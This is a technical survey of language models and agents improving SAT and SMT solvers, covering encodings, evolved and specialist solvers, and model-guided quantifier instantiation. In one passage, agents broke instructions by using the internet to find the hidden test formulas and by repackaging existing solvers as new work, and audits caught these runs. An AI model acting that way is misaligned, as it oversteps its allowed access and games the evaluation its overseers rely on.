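The system checks a rewritten model by putting its solution back into the original model. This caught a plausible mistake in a problem about choosing items that are as far apart as possible. The agent had added a variable for each pair of items, meant to be true exactly when both were chosen, and then deleted the constraint that forced it to be true. It argued that the best solution would make the variable true anyway, because every distance counts towards the total. That holds for the best solution, but a solver that runs out of time may return a worse one in which the variable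 is false for a chosen pair, making the reported total too low. The check can't detect a rewrite that has lost good solutions, because it tests only the solutions the rewrite returns.

### One constraint, two encodings

The same constraint can be encoded as very different sets of clauses. To require that at most one of x₁, …, xₙ is true, the direct encoding adds a clause (¬xᵢ ∨ ¬xⱼ) for every pair of variables. For 1,000 variables, this takes 499,500 clauses.

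The second encoding adds a variable sᵢ for each i up to n − 1, meaning "one of x₁ to xᵢ is true". Its clauses state that xᵢ implies sᵢ, sᵢ implies sᵢ₊₁, and sᵢ implies ¬xᵢ₊₁. For 1,000 variables this takes 2,996 clauses and 999 extra variables. In both encodings, setting one xᵢ to true forces all the others to be false by unit propagation. In the second, the solver can also guess the value of an sᵢ. Setting s₅₀₀ to false makes the first 500 variables false at once, and a learned clause can contain s₅₀₀ where it would otherwise need 500 literals.

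Extra variables can also slow a solver down, and it is hard to predict which encoding will be faster. *SAT Encodings* (Subercaseaux, 2026) reports that the choice routinely changes running times by several orders of magnitude, and that people still make it largely by intuition. A language model can propose encodings, and a program can time them and keep the fastest.

*ShinkaEvolve in Action* (Akiba, 2025) describes such a case from a programming contest. Akiba's team had to reconstruct a maze of rooms and doors from ambiguous hints, and had written a program that turned the hints into a SAT formula. The team gave this program to ShinkaEvolve, a system from Akiba's employer, Sakana AI, that keeps an archive of programs and has language models write variations on the better ones. The score to minimise was the solver's running time. After 320 trials, costing about $60 in total, the time fell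 from 2.86 to 0.44 seconds for a maze of 18 rooms and from 127 to 13 seconds for 24 rooms. The team could then solve mazes of 30 rooms, which it could not do before.

The most important change was to add variables for whether a door of room A leads to room B, without specifying which door of room B it connects to. The team's own variables represented connections between specific doors. If each of 24 rooms has six doors, a door has 144 possible partner doors but only 24 possible destination rooms, so the solver can settle the room first and the exact door later. The team later used the same idea by hand on other problems. The baseline was a hand-written encoding that Akiba calls highly effective, but the evidence comes from a single contest problem, with published timings for two sizes.

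Rewriting an encoding in this way requires knowing what the variables mean, but many formulas reach a solver as bare lists of clauses. At a workshop in July 2026, Fichte and colleagues presented work in which AI agents recover the model behind such a list, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by the Karlsruhe research group SAtRes. A person or program could then use the model to encode the problem better.

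### An open problem in the Game of Life

The same division of labour helped settle an open question about Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of an infinite grid lives or dies according to its eight neighbours. Some configurations can still appear after any number of generations. Salo and Törmä asked in 2022 whether any two finite patterns that occur in such configurations can also occur together in one of them. Gan, Li and Zhu (2026) proved in *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared* that some pairs can't. They constructed a pattern of 3,959 cells that never occurs together with a copy of itself rotated by 90 degrees, at any distance.

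The proof works backwards in time. If the pattern is present now, it must also have been present two generations earlier. It also forces a vertical lane of fixed cells, which gets four rows longer at each end for every four generations further back. The rotated pattern forces a horizontal lane in the same way. Far enough back, the lanes cross and require different values for the same cell.

A SAT solver settled the finite steps. For each step, the formula has a variable for every cell in every generation involved, clauses for the rule of the game, fixed values for the known cells, and one clause requiring at least one predicted cell to differ from its prediction. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the prediction always holds. The largest formula has 122,940 variables and 529,034 clauses. It uses about 63 clauses for each application of the rule, compared with 512 for a direct encoding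 before simplification, because it includes extra variables for counting live neighbours.

Gan and colleagues used OpenAI's models, mainly GPT-5.6, to explore the mathematics, develop the proof and write software. They do not specifically credit a model with the encoding, so this is an example of people and models working together.

A certificate shows that a formula is unsatisfiable, but not that the formula describes the Game of Life, so the researchers also tested the encoding. A cell's next state depends on nine cells, which gives 512 cases. For each case, they used a solver to check that the encoding allowed the correct next state and ruled out the wrong one. They did this for two encodings and four variants of each, and all 8,192 queries gave the expected answer. They also wrote a third encoding separately, without extra variables, and a checker with a machine-checked proof of correctness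 accepted its certificates. They then proved the two new steps again without a SAT solver, by scanning the grid column by column and keeping track of every possible boundary. All of these checks start from the same input patterns, and the argument that extends the finite steps to any number of generations is an ordinary written proof.

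## Do SAT solvers rewritten by language models beat those written by people?

A language model can rewrite a solver's code before the solver runs, which avoids the delay of querying the model at every branch. Solvers rewritten this way beat the ones they started from. On the mixed problems of a SAT Competition, they lead the best other solvers by a few percent. On a single family of similar formulas, they can lead by a factor of ten or more, but solvers tuned to one family usually do badly on others.

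### The improvement loop

Nearly all of these systems run the loop that *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* outlines. A program sends part of the solver's source code to the model, often with the results of earlier attempts, and the model returns a new version. If the code doesn't compile, the program sends the error message back to the model. If it compiles, the program runs the new solver on a set of training formulas, checks its answers and computes its PAR-2 score, in which an unsolved formula counts as twice the time limit. The version with the lowest score becomes the starting point for the next round.

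A change to a branching or restart rule can't cause a wrong answer by itself. But the model is editing C or C++, where a mistake can overwrite memory or delete a clause the solver still needs, so the program has to check the solver's answers as well as its speed.

The score can also mislead when there are few training formulas. With 20 formulas and a limit of 5,000 seconds, each unsolved formula adds 500 seconds to the average. A variant that happens to solve one more formula quickly lowers its average by almost that much, which can outweigh a small but real improvement on the other 19. A loop that tries 50 variants and keeps the best therefore tends to keep lucky ones. Testing the winner on formulas not used in the search shows how much of the gain is real.

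### A new scoring rule and a new restart rule

In *AutoSAT* (2026), Sun, Ye and colleagues had a language model rewrite heuristics inside a simple CDCL solver. The new solvers beat MiniSat, a compact solver that many others have copied, on 12 of 19 sets of formulas, even after a conventional tuner adjusted MiniSat's settings. They beat Kissat, one of the fastest solvers, and its tuned versions on only 4 of the sets.

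AutoModSAT, the system in *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models*, comes from several of the same researchers. The code of Kissat and of CaDiCaL, another leading solver, runs to hundreds of thousands of tokens, too many for the model to read at once, and its parts depend on one another. The researchers therefore wrote a simpler CDCL solver, ModSAT, with seven functions that a model can replace separately. For each set of formulas, a preliminary search picks out the functions worth changing. The model, DeepSeek-V3, then writes, evaluates and repairs the code in three separate roles. Each call takes about 20 seconds and a full round one to two minutes, and the researchers allowed 50 requests per set.

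During the search, each run stops at the original solver's median solving time instead of after 5,000 seconds. This saves a lot of computing time, but the original solver leaves about half the formulas unsolved at that limit, and a variant that helps only on the hardest ones gets no credit.

One of the functions raises a variable's score after a conflict. The core of the change that the model found is a single line:

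```
activity[v] += increment;                                  // before
activity[v] += increment * (1.0 + 0.1 * decisionLevel());  // after
```

The decision level is the number of guesses in force. With an increment of 1, a variable in a conflict five guesses deep now gains 1.5, and one in a conflict 40 guesses deep gains 5. The solver therefore favours variables involved in conflicts deep in the search.

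The new function also updates the solver's heap less often. The heap is a data structure meant to keep the variable with the highest score on top. The original function updates a variable's position whenever its score rises, while the new one does so only if the score exceeds those at the top. This saves work but lets the order below the top become outdated. The solver may then pick a variable that doesn't have the highest score, which can slow it down but can't make its answer wrong.

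The new restart function uses the literal block distance (LBD) of each learned clause, which is the number of different decision levels among its literals. Clauses with a low LBD tend to be more useful. The function keeps two running averages of LBD, one giving 90% weight to its previous value and the other 99%, so the first reacts faster to recent conflicts. If the fast average is more than 1.2 times the slow one, the solver restarts fully. If the ratio is between 1 and 1.2, it goes back part of the way. Otherwise, it backtracks as little as possible.

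Suppose the recent and long-run averages of LBD are both 6 and the next learned clauses all have an LBD of 10. After one clause, the averages are 6.4 and 6.04, a ratio of 1.06, which triggers a partial restart. The ratio is just under 1.2 after four clauses and 1.23 after five, when the solver abandons the region. Glucose introduced restarts based on recent and long-run LBD around 2009, so the model recombined known ideas and chose thresholds that nobody can explain.

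The generated restart function also stores its averages in static variables, which all copies of the solver in the same program share. The tests ran one solver at a time, so this did not affect them, but in a parallel solver the copies would corrupt each other's averages.

### Gains on one family of formulas

The researchers tested AutoModSAT on 11 sets of 20 to 88 formulas each: seven families from the SAT Competitions of 2023 and 2024, three sets that they generated with the constraint language Picat, and one from the chip industry. AutoModSAT's PAR-2 was more than 40% lower than ModSAT's and, on average, more than 30% lower than those of Kissat and CaDiCaL.

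In a stricter comparison, SMAC3, a conventional tool for choosing solver settings, tuned Kissat and CaDiCaL separately for each set. AutoModSAT still had the best PAR-2 score on 8 of the 11 sets. The exceptions were two sets of argumentation problems and Zamkeller, a set of combinatorial formulas generated with Picat. SMAC3 got 50 attempts, the same number as AutoModSAT, but that is few for tuning a solver with dozens of interacting settings.

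On Zamkeller, the tuned version of Kissat won by a wide margin. To find out why, the researchers switched on its tuned settings one at a time, then combined the two most helpful. Most of the gain came from turning off two preprocessing steps, "eliminate" and "simplify". These steps shorten most formulas before the search, but they hurt performance here. None of AutoModSAT's seven functions controls preprocessing, so the model could not have found this change. Turning the steps off by hand also improved AutoModSAT, but it still could not catch up because ModSAT was too weak on these formulas.

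The evolved solvers generalized well to new formulas of the same kind but poorly to other kinds. The researchers expected this, since they designed AutoModSAT to produce a separate solver for each kind of problem. Such a solver could be useful to a company that checks similar circuits every day, but it can't replace a general one.

### Rewriting a whole competition solver

*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system from the chip company NVIDIA in which two Claude models edit entire solver repositories, which contain hundreds of files and tens of thousands of lines of C and C++. The system started from five solvers entered in the 2024 SAT Competition. One model plans the next change from the code, the timings and the failures so far, and the other writes the code, fixes compilation errors and debugs crashes. Each version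 comes with a list of changes, a hypothesis about what they should improve and a file of results.

Testing used 800 computing nodes. At the competition's limit of 5,000 seconds per formula, they can test a solver on all 400 formulas from 2024 in under an hour and a half, so 70 cycles take at most about four days of testing. The score fell quickly in the first five to ten cycles, mainly because the agent combined the strengths of the five starting solvers, and then fell more slowly. Around cycle 50, the evolved solver overtook the winner of the 2025 competition on the 2024 formulas, and by cycle 70 it was ahead of every other solver in the comparison.

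Eleven solver variants crashed on some of the formulas, four failed the correctness or proof checks and nine were significantly slower. If each cycle produced one variant and the groups don't overlap, about a third of the variants were unusable. The system automatically detected these failures and dropped the variants. The correctness and proof checks matter because, under the SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, a single wrong answer or wrong certificate disqualifies a solver.

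The system also depended on rules that people wrote in advance for planning, programming safely, running checks before each test and interpreting the results. The agents added their own rules, which blocked known bad changes and preserved strategies from the best versions. Agents that began without the human-written rules consistently did worse.

### How far ahead was SATLUTION?

Yu and colleagues then ran the evolved solvers on the 2025 competition problems, which had not been used in the search, and reran the top two entrants on their own machines.

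| Solver | Solved in the official 2025 competition | Solved in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| SATLUTION, three best versions | not entered | 347, 345, 344 |
| AE-Kissat-MAB, first place | 327 | 334 |
| kissat-public, second place | 321 | 331 |

The two entrants solved 7 and 10 more problems in the rerun than in the competition because the hardware was different, so SATLUTION's 347 should be compared with the winner's 334 in the rerun, not its 327 in the competition. SATLUTION's best version therefore solved 13 more problems than the winner, or about 4%. Its lead was clearest on problems that took between 1,000 and 4,000 seconds, and it also led on both the satisfiable and the unsatisfiable problems.

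This test was run after the fact, whereas real entrants must choose their solvers in advance and may each enter at most four in the main track. A team that has dozens of evolved versions and knows the test problems can report whichever did best. Yu and colleagues describe the three as their best evolved solvers. If they chose them by their 2025 results, part of the lead comes from that choice, though luck alone is unlikely to have put all three at least ten problems ahead.

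The models could hardly have copied the 2025 entrants. Yu and colleagues used only code and problems from 2024, and any Claude model available when the paper appeared in September 2025 had finished its main training before the competition announced its results that August. The models' training data probably did include the older research behind the winner. The winner's name refers to a multi-armed bandit, a method that switches between heuristics according to how well each has been working, and researchers had been adding bandits to Kissat for years. Some of the 2024 problems probably also resembled 2025 problems, because problem families recur. AutoModSAT's test sets, for example, include argumentation problems from both the 2023 and 2024 competitions.

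Yu and colleagues describe the winners they beat as human-designed, but a language model helped write the first-place solver, AE-Kissat-MAB. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) lists it alongside SATLUTION as a solver that language models optimised from existing code. It won the official competition by 327 problems to 321. The better human baseline is therefore kissat-public, which solved 331 problems in the rerun. SATLUTION's best version solved 16 more.

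Both solvers also build on human work. The University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals* page records an award to Armin Biere, the main developer of Kissat and CaDiCaL, for open-source solvers that formed the basis of many competition winners. SATLUTION could draw on five finished solvers, and its rapid early gains came from combining them. Yu and colleagues' results don't show how much of the lead a person could have gained by merging the same five solvers, or how much a conventional tuner could have gained with the same 800 nodes.

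### The 2026 competition

The 2026 SAT Competition had sub-tracks for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers in its main, experimental, parallel and cloud tracks. These solvers faced the same time limits and certificate requirements as the others, and the organisers offered an award for the best AI-tuned and AI-generated solver in each track.

SAtRes reported that satsuma-iter+kissat won the regular main track, solving 276 problems within 5,000 seconds each. This total can't be compared with the 2025 figures because the problems change every year. The solver combines Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that finds symmetries in a formula and adds constraints that break them. Researchers developed Satsuma, and their work on it won a best-paper award at the SAT 2026 conference. Symmetry breaking also helped the winner of the regular parallel track, which solved 300 problems within 1,000 seconds, compared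 with 282 for the runner-up.

Two teams have reported wins with solvers that language models wrote or tuned. Green and colleagues combined more than a hundred specialised solvers written by agents into one general solver, and report that it won the competition's "SAT track". This probably means first place on satisfiable formulas in one of the AI sub-tracks, since AI-generated solvers could not win the regular ones. Green and colleagues name satsuma-iter+kissat as the overall winner for 2026. The competition normally bans portfolios that merely bundle core solvers from different groups, but exempts solvers that the entrants wrote entirely themselves.

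The other team, from Huawei and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, won the satisfiable group of the parallel AI track, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *LLM For Algorithm Design，华为联合团队斩获SAT 2026大赛AI赛道冠军* (2026). In Huawei's pipeline, several agents propose, test and combine changes across the whole code base. The pipeline also records which changes worked on which kinds of formula, so that later rounds can reuse them.

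机器之心 adds that an AI-tuned solver had to outperform the best ordinary solver to win a prize. If so, the win would be strong evidence, at least for satisfiable formulas. But the competition's own track description sets no such condition for the AI sub-tracks. It sets a similar one only for the experimental track, where a solver must beat one of the main track's top three.

Both wins were on satisfiable formulas, where a solver needs to find only one satisfying assignment, so a lucky guess can end the search early, unlike on unsatisfiable formulas. Without solved counts for the AI sub-tracks, neither win can be compared with the 276 problems that satsuma-iter+kissat solved.

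Green and colleagues ran the main-track winners from 2023 to 2026 on 189 families of formulas, with a limit of 600 seconds per formula, and noted which solver was best on each family's training formulas. Kissat's 2024 version was best on 32.0% of the families, AE-Kissat-MAB on 30.5%, satsuma-iter+kissat on 20.6% and the 2023 winner on 16.9%. So AE-Kissat-MAB, which language models had optimised, did about as well as the human-written winner from the year before.

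### A new solver for every family

Since no general solver is best everywhere, Green and colleagues had agents write a separate solver from scratch for each of the 189 families. People also specialise solvers when the benefit is large enough. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* notes that GipSAT, which Su and colleagues wrote without a language model, is a lightweight CDCL solver for the queries of one hardware verification method. Writing 189 such solvers by hand would rarely be worth the effort.

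The families come from the Global Benchmark Database, which holds 31,809 formulas from more than twenty years of competitions. For each family, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol received 80% of the formulas, up to two hours of working time and up to ten evaluations. The researchers kept the other 20% hidden. They prompted the agent to work out what problem the formulas encode and solve it directly, and to answer "unknown" for any formula that did not fit.

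One family of formulas encodes the problem of placing too many rooks on a chessboard. The agent's solver recognises the rooks and the board in the clauses. If each row holds at most one rook, then n rows hold at most n, so a formula that requires n + 1 rooks is unsatisfiable. CDCL cannot count directly, so it has to search for the contradiction clause by clause.

A specialist also has to prove its answers to a checker. The researchers ran three agents per family, each with a different proof format. One format, VeriPB, lets a proof add up inequalities over 0-1 variables, so it can express the rook argument in a few steps. The researchers kept the solver that scored best on the training formulas, then ran it on the hidden formulas against whichever of the four competition winners had done best on the training formulas.

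The specialist was faster on 121 of the 189 families (64%). It lowered PAR-2 by a geometric mean factor of 12, or 5 when the time included checking the proof. The gains varied widely, and on 32 families the specialists' scores were more than 1,000 times lower before checking. On one family, a specialist that was 917 times faster than the baseline became more than three times slower once checking was included, because it quickly wrote proofs that were slow to check.

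On the largest families, the specialist solvers sometimes performed badly. In the agile family of 2,597 circuit formulas, the best general solver solved 499 of the 520 held-out formulas, while the three specialists solved 341, 166 and 98.

The agents improved performance by choosing a known method that suited each problem family, such as a graph algorithm, and implementing it efficiently, not by inventing new algorithms. Green and colleagues used language models to classify 567 specialist solvers: 61% built assignments or proofs directly from the problem's structure, 58% used CDCL, and only 16% used CDCL alone.

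Specialist solvers benefited more from clear encodings than from compact ones. On one set of pigeonhole problems, the fastest specialist used the direct encoding, which is bulky and was among the worst for the general solvers. It probably helped the specialist because an agent can recognise a simple encoding more easily.

### Do the specialists only fit their training formulas?

Within a family, the specialists generalised well. The median ratio of a solver's score on hidden formulas to its score on training formulas was 1.01, compared with 1.00 for the general solvers, which had trained on neither set. The hidden score was more than ten times worse for 6.0% of the submitted solvers and more than ten times better for 4.6%. If the agents had memorised the training formulas, the first percentage would be much larger than the second.

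The specialist solver for the coloring-clique family failed worst. The family has eleven formulas, one of which is shuffled, meaning that its variables are renamed and its clauses reordered. That formula happened to fall in the hidden set, so the agent never saw a shuffled example. The solver it wrote scored about 10,000 times worse than the baseline, but 14 times better when the shuffled formula was excluded. Specialists for other families handled shuffled formulas well when the training set included some.

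When the researchers ran each specialist solver on all the families other than its own, most quickly returned "unknown" on most of them, and only 27 attempted more than half. Returning "unknown" is safer than giving a slow or wrong answer, but a general solver made from these specialists still needs a way to handle unfamiliar formulas. The competition keeps adding such formulas because every team in the main track has to submit 20 new ones.

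In the cross-family runs, the checkers rejected answers in only seven combinations of specialist and family. In six, the cause was a bug in a proof-checking tool, which Green and colleagues reported to its developers. In the seventh, a solver for circuit-routing formulas read its input in 64-kilobyte blocks and dropped a minus sign that fell at the end of a block, which turned a negated variable into a plain one. Lines that long had not occurred in the solver's own family. A checker that reads the formula independently catches such errors.

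The agents sometimes broke the rules too. Green and colleagues told them not to use the internet because, in early trials, the agents kept finding information about the hidden formulas, all of which are public. An audit of the 567 runs for network use and for existing solvers packaged as new ones found seven violations. The researchers repeated those runs, and a second audit found no problems.

### What specialisation costs, and where it stops helping

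An average run took an hour and a half and cost $37, mostly for the model. The agents' first submissions took 28 minutes on average, cost about $11 and improved on the baseline by a factor of 1.7. Whether specialising a solver is worthwhile depends on how many formulas remain to be solved. In Green and colleagues' simulations, which counted the time needed to write the solver, a general solver was usually best for a small batch, but specialisation was best on most families once there were more than 2,000 formulas.

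Those figures measure solvers on isolated formulas. Green and colleagues also put specialists into five existing programs and compared them with each program's own solver. The table shows how many times faster the specialist was, so a number below 1 means it was slower. The second column compares it with general solvers on hidden formulas taken from the program. The next two columns show the speedup on new tasks inside the program, counting only tasks that both solvers finished.

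| Program and task | Hidden formulas | New tasks, no checking | New tasks, answers checked | New tasks compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan, comparing circuits | 13.3 | 3.47 | 2.17 | 8 of 16 |
| OpenROAD, comparing circuits | 72.1 | 2.81 | 1.21 | 32 of 32 |
| CBMC, verifying C programs | 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 13 of 15 |
| Kani, verifying Rust programs | 10.5 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 3 of 7 |
| Conda, choosing package versions | 11.8 | 1.20 | 0.89 | 1 of 4 |

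The specialized solvers helped with circuits and slowed down program verification, although they had beaten the general solvers on formulas from all five programs. One reason for the slowdown is that CBMC and Kani normally send related queries to a single running solver, which keeps what it learns between queries, while a specialized solver starts over on each one. The specialized solvers also spend time writing proofs, which the programs' own solvers don't do. For Conda, the table's baseline is the older of its two backends. The newer one, which has a purpose-built solver for package versions, was about 20 times faster than the specialized solver, even when the latter ran without checking.

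The specialist solver's gains on OpenTitan cover only eight of the 16 new tasks. It did not support the other eight, which the program's own solver finished. A company could run the original solver on those, as long as the specialist detects that they are unsupported and exits quickly.

### General solvers written from nothing

It is harder to gain from writing a general solver from scratch, because established solvers already contain decades of improvements. The SMT solver that Janota and Olšák's agent wrote without any human code came close to Z3, but only on one theory, equality with uninterpreted functions, and its answers were checked less strictly than in a competition. This shows that an agent can reproduce known techniques, but gives little reason to use its solver instead of Z3.

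*Can LLMs Build a MaxSAT Solver from Papers?* (2026) describes CoreForge, a MaxSAT solver that language models built from research papers. MaxSAT is the problem of satisfying the most valuable set of clauses when they can't all hold. For example, if a and b can't both be true, and making a true is worth 2 while making b true is worth 3, the best answer makes b true and gives up the 2 for a.

MaxSAT answers are harder to check than SAT answers. A checker can easily confirm that an assignment satisfies the compulsory clauses and add up the weight of the optional clauses it violates. But if the lowest possible total is 2, a faulty solver could return an assignment with a total of 3 and still pass this check. Ruling out a total below 2 requires a proof of unsatisfiability. Comparing answers with another MaxSAT solver catches many such errors but requires a solver that already works.

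CoreForge supports a modest role for language models. They could do a substantial part of the construction when people guided them over many rounds, benchmarked the code and validated the answers externally. The paper identifies trust and autonomy as the main remaining difficulties, and leaves to future work an agent that reads the literature, proposes an implementation, runs the benchmarks and repairs its own failures.

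## Can a language model find the instantiations an SMT solver misses?

Extra time rarely helps an SMT solver with quantified formulas. Lv, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Quantified SMT Solving over Uninterpreted Functions*, ran Z3 and cvc5 on 1,481 of them. Z3 solved 436 within 24 seconds and 439 within 20 minutes, and cvc5 solved 226 under either limit. A stuck solver often needs one particular value for a quantified variable, and its rules for choosing values never produce it. A language model can suggest such a value. Since one good suggestion may be enough, waiting several seconds for the model matters much less than it would at every branch of a SAT search.

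Two systems built on this idea solved between 1.8 and 5 times as many problems as the solver alone. Most of the gain came from satisfiable formulas, where the model narrows the search for a solution instead of supplying a missing instance. Random guesses accounted for between a third and just over half of the gain in the one system where they were tested.

### How a solver misses an instance

Program verifiers rely mainly on E-matching, which fails when the problem contains no term that fits the pattern. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) gives an example in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. A statement about all the entries of a sequence s has the pattern is_even(s.index(i)). Proving a later assertion requires the statement at i = 3, but is_even(s.index(3)) appears nowhere in the problem. The solver therefore never tries i = 3, which a human reader would try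 immediately, and the assertion fails.

A solver has other methods, such as model-based instantiation, which looks for values that break a candidate solution. Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026) note in *Sundance* that verifiers usually switch these methods off. Their solver, which omits them, proved 90.2% of 4,086 Verus queries within 60 seconds. Those queries all came from projects that people had already verified with Z3, often after adding hints, so the result provides little evidence about problems on which a solver gets stuck.

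### Two safe ways to use a guess

LinguaArray, the system for quantified array problems by Lv and colleagues, has a language model suggest terms and constraints. Their simplest example has three parts:

- 0 ≤ t < n
- x < 0
- for all i, if 0 ≤ i < n, then read(write(a, t, x), i) ≥ 0

The last part requires every entry in range to be at least 0 once the program has stored x at position t. Substituting t for i gives "if 0 ≤ t < n, then read(write(a, t, x), t) ≥ 0". The first part makes the condition true, and reading position t returns the x stored there, so x ≥ 0. This contradicts x < 0, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

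Model-based instantiation can find t in an example this small. In the benchmark problems, several layers of definitions may hide the index, or the quantified variable may stand for an array, which leaves far more values to choose from.

The first soundness rule covers guessed terms. Let F be a formula that asserts "for all i, φ(i)", and let F′ be F with that assertion replaced by φ(t₁) ∧ … ∧ φ(tₖ), where t₁, …, tₖ are the guessed terms. Any assignment that satisfies F makes φ true for every value of i, including the values of the guessed terms, so it also satisfies F′. Therefore, if the solver shows that F′ is unsatisfiable, F is unsatisfiable too.

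The proof fails if the quantified statement is negated, because "not every entry is positive" doesn't imply that entry 3 is not positive. LinguaArray therefore first moves negations inward, which turns "not for all" into "for some, not", and then replaces only the remaining "for all" statements.

The second rule covers guessed constraints. For any constraint c, an assignment that satisfies both F and c also satisfies F.

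A harder example from the same paper uses this rule. Here a and b are arrays whose entries are themselves arrays, and the formula makes two demands:

- For every array x, if x is stored at position i of a, then entry 0 of the array at position j is k.
- For some array y, if y is stored at position i of b, then entry 0 of the array at position j is not k.

Trying arrays one by one for x would never end. But if i ≠ j, the stored array is not the one being read, so x and y drop out. The demands become a[j][0] = k and b[j][0] ≠ k, which are easy to satisfy. Once the model suggests i ≠ j, the solver can find a solution and the problem is settled. (With i = j, every array would need k as its first entry, which is impossible.)

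Neither rule works in reverse. If F′ is satisfiable, F may still be unsatisfiable, because the model may have guessed too few terms. If F and c together are unsatisfiable, F alone may still be satisfiable. In that case, LinguaArray runs the solver on F together with "not c". Every assignment makes c either true or false, so if both versions are unsatisfiable, F is too. If the second version is satisfiable, its solution also satisfies F. A wrong guess can therefore still help by splitting the problem into two cases.

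### Guessing a whole function

The AquaForte system (Lv, Dong and colleagues, January 2026) applies the second rule to uninterpreted functions, which only the formula constrains. The language model proposes a full definition, and the solver checks whether the formula holds under it.

In their example, f(2x) = 2x and g(2x) = 2x for every real number x. The language model outputs f(x) = x and g(x) = x, which turns both equations into 2x = 2x. The solver immediately confirms that the formula is satisfiable. Without these definitions, a solver would have to build f from information about points written as 2x, and it may generate instances forever.

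However, a definition can't show that f and g must be equal. To prove that, the solver assumes f(d) ≠ g(d) for some number d. It then needs the instance x = d/2, which gives f(d) = d and g(d) = d, a contradiction. Guessing f(x) = x and g(x) = x doesn't supply that instance. It only shows that these definitions don't satisfy the negated goal, and others might. AquaForte should therefore help mostly with satisfiable formulas, and its results support this.

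When the solver refutes a set of definitions, AquaForte adds a clause stating that at least one function differs from its guessed definition. This is safe but rules out only one combination among infinitely many. AquaForte can then show the model the failed attempts and ask it to guess again. It also asks the model for E-matching patterns, which could in principle help with unsatisfiable formulas. If no guess works, the solver runs on the original formula with the extra clauses.

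In the main test, AquaForte asked GPT-4.1 only once per problem, with a limit of 24 seconds. The table shows the results with Z3.

| Problems | Satisfiable, Z3 alone | Satisfiable, AquaForte | Unsatisfiable, Z3 alone | Unsatisfiable, AquaForte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmarks (281) | 16 | 58 | 104 | 107 |
| Mathematical functions (600) | 275 | 429 | 29 | 29 |
| Sums of squares (600) | 12 | 162 | 0 | 0 |
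| Total (1,481) | 303 | 649 | 133 | 136 |

The number of problems Z3 solved rose from 436 to 785, and the number cvc5 solved rose from 226 to 641. Almost all of cvc5's gain was again on satisfiable formulas. It solved 520 of these, up from 108, while its total on unsatisfiable formulas rose only from 118 to 121.

The researchers created 1,200 of the 1,481 problems themselves, and those problems suit a language model. For each sum-of-squares problem, they added up the squares of up to four polynomials and asked for three functions whose squares have the same total. If they used three polynomials or fewer, those polynomials are one answer, and a model can try to recover them by factoring. The other set contains school-style questions, such as finding a function with f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Only 45 (13%) of the 349 additional problems that Z3 solved were standard benchmarks, and the share was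 the same for cvc5.

AquaForte's gain on the standard benchmarks is smaller but harder to dismiss. Most of these benchmarks belong to UFNIRA, a category that mixes uninterpreted functions with nonlinear arithmetic. SMT-COMP's *UFNIRA (Single Query Track)* (2025) lists 266 problems, and no entrant showed any of them to be satisfiable. AquaForte raised the number of standard problems shown to be satisfiable from 16 to 58 with Z3 and from 0 to 50 with cvc5. On unsatisfiable problems, changing the solver helped at least as much as adding the language model. In the competition, the theorem prover iProver refuted 90 of the 266 problems and cvc5 refuted 83, while AquaForte raised cvc5's count on the 281 standard problems from 91 to 95.

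AquaForte's lead also shrinks against a stronger baseline. On the full set, cvc5 solved 389 problems with counterexample-guided instantiation, which uses violations of the quantified statement to work out new terms. That setting found 337 problems satisfiable, and cvc5's default setting found 118 unsatisfiable. No problem can be both, so running the two settings side by side would solve at least 455. That would cut AquaForte's lead over cvc5 from 415 problems to at most 186.

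There was no control that tried simple guesses, such as f(x) = 0 or f(x) = x for every function. Such guesses would take almost no compute, and without them we can't tell how many of the definitions needed a language model.

The reported running times are also too favourable because they leave out the language model's response time, which averaged 7.6 seconds for GPT-4.1. On satisfiable standard problems, the reported times are 0.09 seconds for AquaForte and 0.15 for Z3, but with the model call included, AquaForte takes about 50 times as long as Z3. The omission affects the number of problems solved less, since raising the time limit to 1,200 seconds only increased AquaForte's total with Z3 from 785 to 788.

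Extra attempts helped more than extra time. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 833 problems with Z3 after one round and 953 after ten, though the gains tapered off after five to seven rounds.

### LinguaArray and the random control

The evaluation of LinguaArray avoids several of these weaknesses. All 1,015 problems are standard benchmarks, the 1,200-second limit includes the model's response time, and the evaluation includes controls with empty and random proposals. In each round, the model receives the formula with shortened names and answers two separate requests, one for terms to instantiate and one for constraints to add. A program discards suggestions that use unknown symbols or the wrong type, which removed 13.2% of the term suggestions and 1.65% of the constraints from DeepSeek-V3.2. After up to ten rounds, the solver runs on the original formula for the remaining time.

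The random control collects the variable-free terms in the formula, groups them by type and adds basic constants. It then draws terms at random, or combines them into random equations and inequalities. Everything else, including the ten rounds, stays the same.

| System | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 alone | 113 | 28 | 141 |
| Z3, empty proposals | 114 | 29 | 143 |
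| Z3, random proposals | 386 | 50 | 436 |
| Z3, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 537 | 164 | 701 |
| cvc5 alone, best single setting | 280 | 41 | 321 |
| cvc5, empty proposals | 281 | 41 | 322 |
| cvc5, random proposals | 387 | 58 | 445 |
| cvc5, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 494 | 165 | 659 |
| cvc5, competition settings | 233 | 155 | 388 |

Empty proposals gave almost no improvement, so simplifying the formula and calling the solver repeatedly does little by itself. Random proposals account for 295 of the 560 problems that Z3 gained (53%) and 124 of the 338 that cvc5 gained (37%).

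Random proposals achieved a much larger share of the model's gain on satisfiable formulas (64% with Z3 and 50% with cvc5) than on unsatisfiable ones (16% and 14%). A satisfiable formula often has many solutions, and a random constraint that leaves one of them in place may make it easier to find. Refuting an unsatisfiable formula requires particular terms. If a formula has 50 candidate terms and the proof needs one specific pair, a random draw of two finds it once in 2,500 tries. The model's understanding of the formula therefore matters most for finding missing instances.

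DeepSeek-V3.2 also needed fewer attempts than the random control. With Z3, it solved about half of the 1,015 problems in its first round, more than the control solved in ten rounds.

### Would other solver settings have found the same answers?
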